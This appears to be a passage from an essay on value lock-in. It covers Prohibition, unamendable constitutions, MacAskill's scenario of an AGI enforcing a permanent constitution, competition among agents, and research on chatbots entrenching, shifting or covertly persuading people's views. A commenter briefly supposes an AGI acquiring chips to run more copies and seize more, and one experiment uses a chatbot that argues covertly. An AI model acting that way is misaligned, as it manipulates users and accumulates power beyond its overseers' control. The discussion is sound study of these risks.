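The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in January 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from the following year. Repeal required approval by two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the 48 states, so 13 states could have blocked it. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had helped to write the amendment, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Another amendment repealed the ban in December 1933.

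Prohibition was hard to reverse in law but not in most other ways. Many Americans had never stopped drinking, and some brewers had stayed in business by making other products. Opponents could still campaign and vote, and the Depression gave them a new argument, that a legal alcohol industry would bring jobs and tax revenue. Congress sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions, bypassing legislatures where supporters of the ban were strong. Repeal could not help people who had died from poisoned alcohol, and it left each state free to keep its own ban, as Mississippi did until 1966.

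If Prohibition had persuaded most people that drinking was wrong, the same legal obstacle might have kept it in force for generations. A value system is harder to reverse once it has won people over, whether or not it is good, so a bad trial is most likely to become permanent when it also changes people's minds.

### Clauses that forbid amendment

Some constitutions protect certain values from amendment by any majority. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and democratic government, or the division of the country into states that take part in making federal law. Its drafters remembered that in 1933 a two-thirds vote of parliament had given Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. But under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether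 that constitution could abandon the protected principles.

A ban on future amendments can also protect a great wrong. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

Whether such a clause is worth having depends on how confident its drafters are in the value and how far they trust later majorities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a later majority would abandon the value if it is right, and a 50% chance if it is wrong. If abandoning a right value is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the clause does more good than harm only if its drafters are more than about 91% sure of the value. That may be a reasonable level of confidence in human dignity, but it would be hard to justify for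 private salaries after a year's trial.

### Why advanced AI could make values last longer

MacAskill argues that values have kept changing partly because people in power died. They also could not fully control what the next generation would value, or build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. New technology, natural disasters and foreign rivals upset even careful plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can, could weaken all of these sources of change.

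MacAskill's main example is a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. The government builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and gives it authority over military and police robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rival countries could use the same method to enforce a permanent treaty.

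Other technologies could have similar effects without a world government. Leaders might live indefinitely or run many digital copies of themselves. People might edit their minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics, perhaps under pressure to prove their loyalty. They might also choose the preferences of AIs and eventually of their children. Prohibition ended partly because people who disliked it kept their tastes and their votes, but a government that designed its citizens to approve of that government would face no such opposition. MacAskill adds that even well-meaning parents could end moral progress by choosing their children's preferences, if progress depends on each generation forming its own views.

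Settling space could also lock in the distribution of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them for as long as they like. But this alone would not lock in anybody's values, according to a footnote in the collected Forethought essays, since ideas could still spread between settlements.

MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

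### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these technologies has to be ready when a group first takes power. Lock-in escape velocity could begin with a world government that secures its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. The scope of the lock-in can also grow. Leaders who at first protect only their own positions might later lock in particular laws, and a minimal set of shared moral norms might lead step by step to a much more detailed one.

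The collected essays give a mathematical condition for such a regime to have some chance of lasting forever. If *h*(*t*) is its risk of ending at time *t*, given that it has lasted until then, the probability that it is still in place at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *h*(*s*) d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*.

This probability stays above zero forever only if the total risk over all future time is finite, so the risk must eventually fall faster than 1/*t*.

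Suppose each term of office is twice as long as the last, starting with ten years. If the chance of losing power is 20% in the first term and halves with each later term, the regime has about a 65% chance of never ending. If the chance stays at 20% a term, the regime is certain to end eventually, but it still has an 11% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. The argument therefore does not depend on literal permanence, because 10,000 years would be long enough to matter to the people living under the regime.

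The argument's weakest assumption is that the risk keeps falling. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people and removed his rivals, yet three years after his death his successor denounced him. MacAskill would reply that an immortal Stalin would have had no successor. But living longer also gives a ruler more time to make mistakes, and a government that fixes its AGI's goals early may be unable to correct an error in them. If the original AGI misunderstands the constitution, every copy will too, and checking the copies against the original will preserve the misunderstanding.

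MacAskill also has to explain why the future should differ from a past in which almost nothing stayed fixed. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison assumes that something slows historical change and that nothing will start it again. He expects society to reach "technological maturity", when it has discovered nearly everything it can and no new invention can upset the existing order. Nobody knows how soon that could happen, or whether it would give rulers as much control as he supposes. He is not confident either, and says only that such events are reasonably likely.

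His most hopeful example is that the founders of the United States may have locked in some of their liberal values, if those values go on to shape institutions that AGI enforces. But the example can be read differently, since the Constitution has lasted partly because people could amend it. It permitted slavery at first and later abolished it, and it contained Prohibition for less than 15 years. Its procedure for changing the rules has persisted best, and such a procedure lowers *q*.

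### Whether good values survive competition

Competition can permanently remove values even in a divided world, where no single group could lock in its own. Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, raises the concern that power wins competitions and power is not the same as goodness. If every sacrifice of leisure, beauty or concern for the weak brings a small advantage, the groups that make those sacrifices may end up with everything.

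A society that keeps its choices reversible can lose ground to competitors, because small differences in growth compound. If two groups start with equal resources and one grows 1% faster per period, it will hold 73% of the total after a hundred periods and more than 99% after five hundred. The slower group need not do anything wrong by its own standards. It might just spend more time reflecting, or pay to keep old institutions working in case it wants them back.

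Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from competitions in which one side's values give it an advantage, two problems that people often confuse. An agreement could help both sides in an arms race, since both would prefer to spend less on weapons, but it does not help in the second case. People sometimes assume that values cannot give one side an advantage, because anyone with good values can copy a ruthless rival's strategy and then use the winnings for something better. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the researcher Paul Christiano.

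The assumption fails against agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use it for something else would hold back. Others can't bargain with them to spare the galaxy, because burning it is what they want. Good agents could also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or have fragile humans to protect. Rivals who never stop to reflect might move faster, even if reflection would make them horrified by their own strategy.

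The obvious remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or from growing too powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because it could require tight control over reproduction, technology and the settlement of space, and might lead to tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention. His remedy for competition therefore risks creating the concentrated power that worries MacAskill. A society that wants to keep its options open needs a central authority strong enough to stop a few dangerous competitors but too weak to entrench itself.

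The competitive future may also be less bleak than it sounds. Carlsmith notes that even locust-like agents would have to solve hard problems and build spaceships, and that consciousness might come with any sufficiently intelligent mind. He concedes that he chose a value system designed to win, and that real competition may never produce it. A commenter on another talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, disagreed with what they took to be its suggestion that competition might favour friendship, play and democracy, partly because an AGI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself to seize still more. Nobody has evidence from a world of competing AGIs, and Carlsmith warns that the success of liberal societies over the past century is a small sample of possible political arrangements.

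### The lock-in hypothesis

Values can also become entrenched without a ruler or a contest. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary use of chatbots could entrench them. People tell an AI their opinions, developers train it on what people say, and it repeats those opinions back to them.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations, reports the resulting belief to an AI and then hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat this summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs and includes them in its next summary.

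Let *N* be the total number of people and the AI combined, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Shared confidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If this product is at most 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in old opinions grows faster than new evidence accumulates, and the probability of converging on the truth is zero.

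With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101, so beliefs go wrong if both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.11, each round trip multiplies shared confidence by 1.21, so an early opinion counts nearly seven times as much after ten trips and almost 14,000 times as much after fifty. If both are 0.09, the opinion's influence shrinks to about an eighth after ten trips. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical tests, all 15 runs settled on a false value when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 1.1, whereas runs at 0.9 converged towards the truth.

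The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the weights may shrink as the group grows. If the AI gives all 100 people together only the weight of one person, λ₁ is 0.01, and beliefs go wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. A "false" belief in this model can also be nearly right. The average of 100 independent first impressions is typically a tenth as wrong as any one of them, so a group that fixed on it might be close to the truth. Early opinions that share a bias are more dangerous, because the group couldn't use later evidence to correct them.

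Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions, and each person then revised their own. On each topic, people's opinions converged near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

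Real people might not behave this way. The simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence. One model also played every part, so its biases could have made them converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of groups that revised stories, in which AI-only groups lost diversity while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance.

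### What the chat records show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with specific ideas on the smallest branches and general ones near the trunk. They counted messages as more diverse if two concepts chosen at random tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

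Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The timing of the changes fits the hypothesis better, because the trend on the main measure turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Since habits usually change gradually, a sudden turn suggests that the new version contributed to it.

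Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, comparing each with their own earlier messages. All six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. They call the evidence preliminary because something else might have changed on the release dates. The measure also records what people discussed, not what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly to edit sermons would mention a narrower range of ideas without holding narrower views.

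These models are several generations old, and later research has not settled the question. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, report that people who use AI for creative work often produce better work individually but more similar work as a group. They say that nobody has studied the full loop, in which this more uniform work trains the next AI. They do not think uniformity is inevitable, since people may use different models, ask different questions or ignore the advice.

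User feedback might even make models' political answers diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a group that was 90% Democrats and the other from a group that was 90% Republicans. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a small test with a single model, mixing everybody's feedback cut this divergence from 31.9% to 3.8%.

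That remedy creates a dilemma for a society that wants to preserve several value systems. If each model learns only from its own users' feedback, it may reinforce their views, but if the models share feedback, everyone consults an authority that has learned from everyone else, the arrangement Qiu and colleagues warn about.

### How far AI changes what people think

The feedback loop depends on people giving real weight to what an AI tells them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured this over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use with 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive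 conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

This is reassuring about short-term covert influence on one policy, but less so about slow changes in values. If an effect of that size repeated every eight weeks without fading, it would reach six or seven points in a year, though nothing in the experiment suggests that this would happen. The chatbot was also arguing against what people already believed, whereas in the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, people hear what they and others already think.

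Chatbots may not be good at strengthening existing views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen some participants' views and weaken others'. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, with no sign that they increased it. If this holds more widely, conversations with AI may be more likely to weaken a community's values than to entrench them.

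AI is nonetheless very persuasive when people choose to listen. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed minds more than championship debaters did, and raised nearly three times as much in charitable donations as professional canvassers. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little sign of this persuasiveness in that year's US elections. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. A community trying out a new value system might seek an AI's moral advice, and its members would then be more like willing participants in an experiment than like those voters.

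Some of this influence is reversible. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had an AI persuade people to believe more strongly in a conspiracy theory, then showed that a later correction could undo the effect. A correction works on a false claim because someone else knows the facts, but a person who has come to care less about equality may not have made a factual mistake that anyone could correct.

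Personal AI assistants might slow changes in values without persuading anybody of anything new. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a record of their values and pull them back towards it. Meanwhile, experience pulls people towards the values that would serve them best as conditions change. If conditions change at a steady rate, and everyone is otherwise alike, the equations imply that people's values lag behind by

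(1/*w*) × (1 + *s*/*u*) periods,

where *w* is how fast people learn from experience, *s* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *u* is how fast it updates its record. When *w* is 0.1, people without an assistant are 10 periods behind. An assistant with a pull of 0.2 increases the lag to 30 periods if it updates at a rate of 0.1, but only to 14 if it updates at 0.5. If it never updates its record, people's values move only a third as fast as conditions do, and the gap grows without limit.

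Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they may keep relying on it even when both they and the assistant are badly out of date. The researchers do not claim that the values best suited to current conditions are morally right. A society under pressure to accept slavery, for instance, might be better off with assistants that reminded people of what they used to think.

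### Keeping a trial reversible

In the first worked example, a trial with *q* at 0.5 is worth 5.9, so a community should stay with its old arrangement, which is worth 6.0. If the community can reduce *q* to 0.2, the trial is worth 6.44. Precautions that achieve this are worth taking if they lower the trial's value by less than 0.44.

An expiry date is one of the simplest ways to make an adopted value easier to reverse, because it changes what happens when people can't agree. Suppose 60 of a kibbutz's 100 members want to end private salaries after a trial, and any change in the rules needs 75 votes. If the salaries continue until repealed, the 60 are 15 votes short. With an expiry date, the salaries end unless 75 members vote to keep them, and at most 40 would.

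Britain abolished hanging for murder after a trial period. In 1965 Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder until July 1970, after which it would have returned automatically unless both houses voted otherwise. They voted to make abolition permanent in December 1969. It mattered that Parliament tried out abolition rather than hanging, because executions cannot be undone if the policy is later reversed.

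Expiry dates end some laws. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because its supporters could not get it renewed. But when 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 neared expiry, Congress made 14 of them permanent. These cases show that an expiry date can force a decision, but not that the decision will be better. An expiry date also gives little protection if the people who gained power from the trial control the vote on renewal, which is how lock-in escape velocity would begin.

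A pilot can include a return to the old arrangement before people decide whether to keep the new one. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006, then stopped, and residents voted on the charge that September. A narrow majority in the city supported it, and the charge returned the following year. Communities could test a value system the same way, although a few weeks of living the old way might not be enough to revive old habits or loyalties. Pilots also have to be able to fail, as many of China's did.

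The right to leave limits the harm to people who dislike a trial, but only if they can afford to leave, and many kibbutz members could not. People also need somewhere to go, and they would have nowhere if one constitution covered the whole world.

A control group helps separate a trial's effects from drift. It can also keep the old way of life going, so that other people have something to return to. Qiu and colleagues propose controlled experiments on the lock-in hypothesis, in which a browser extension would alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

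Researchers studying AI's influence on values may soon find it hard to get a control group. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that developers can save old data and filter out text written by AI, but this does not preserve a group of people whose thinking AI has not influenced. Even people who avoid chatbots live among others who use them. To compare whole communities with and without AI, researchers would have to recruit the communities without it while some still exist.
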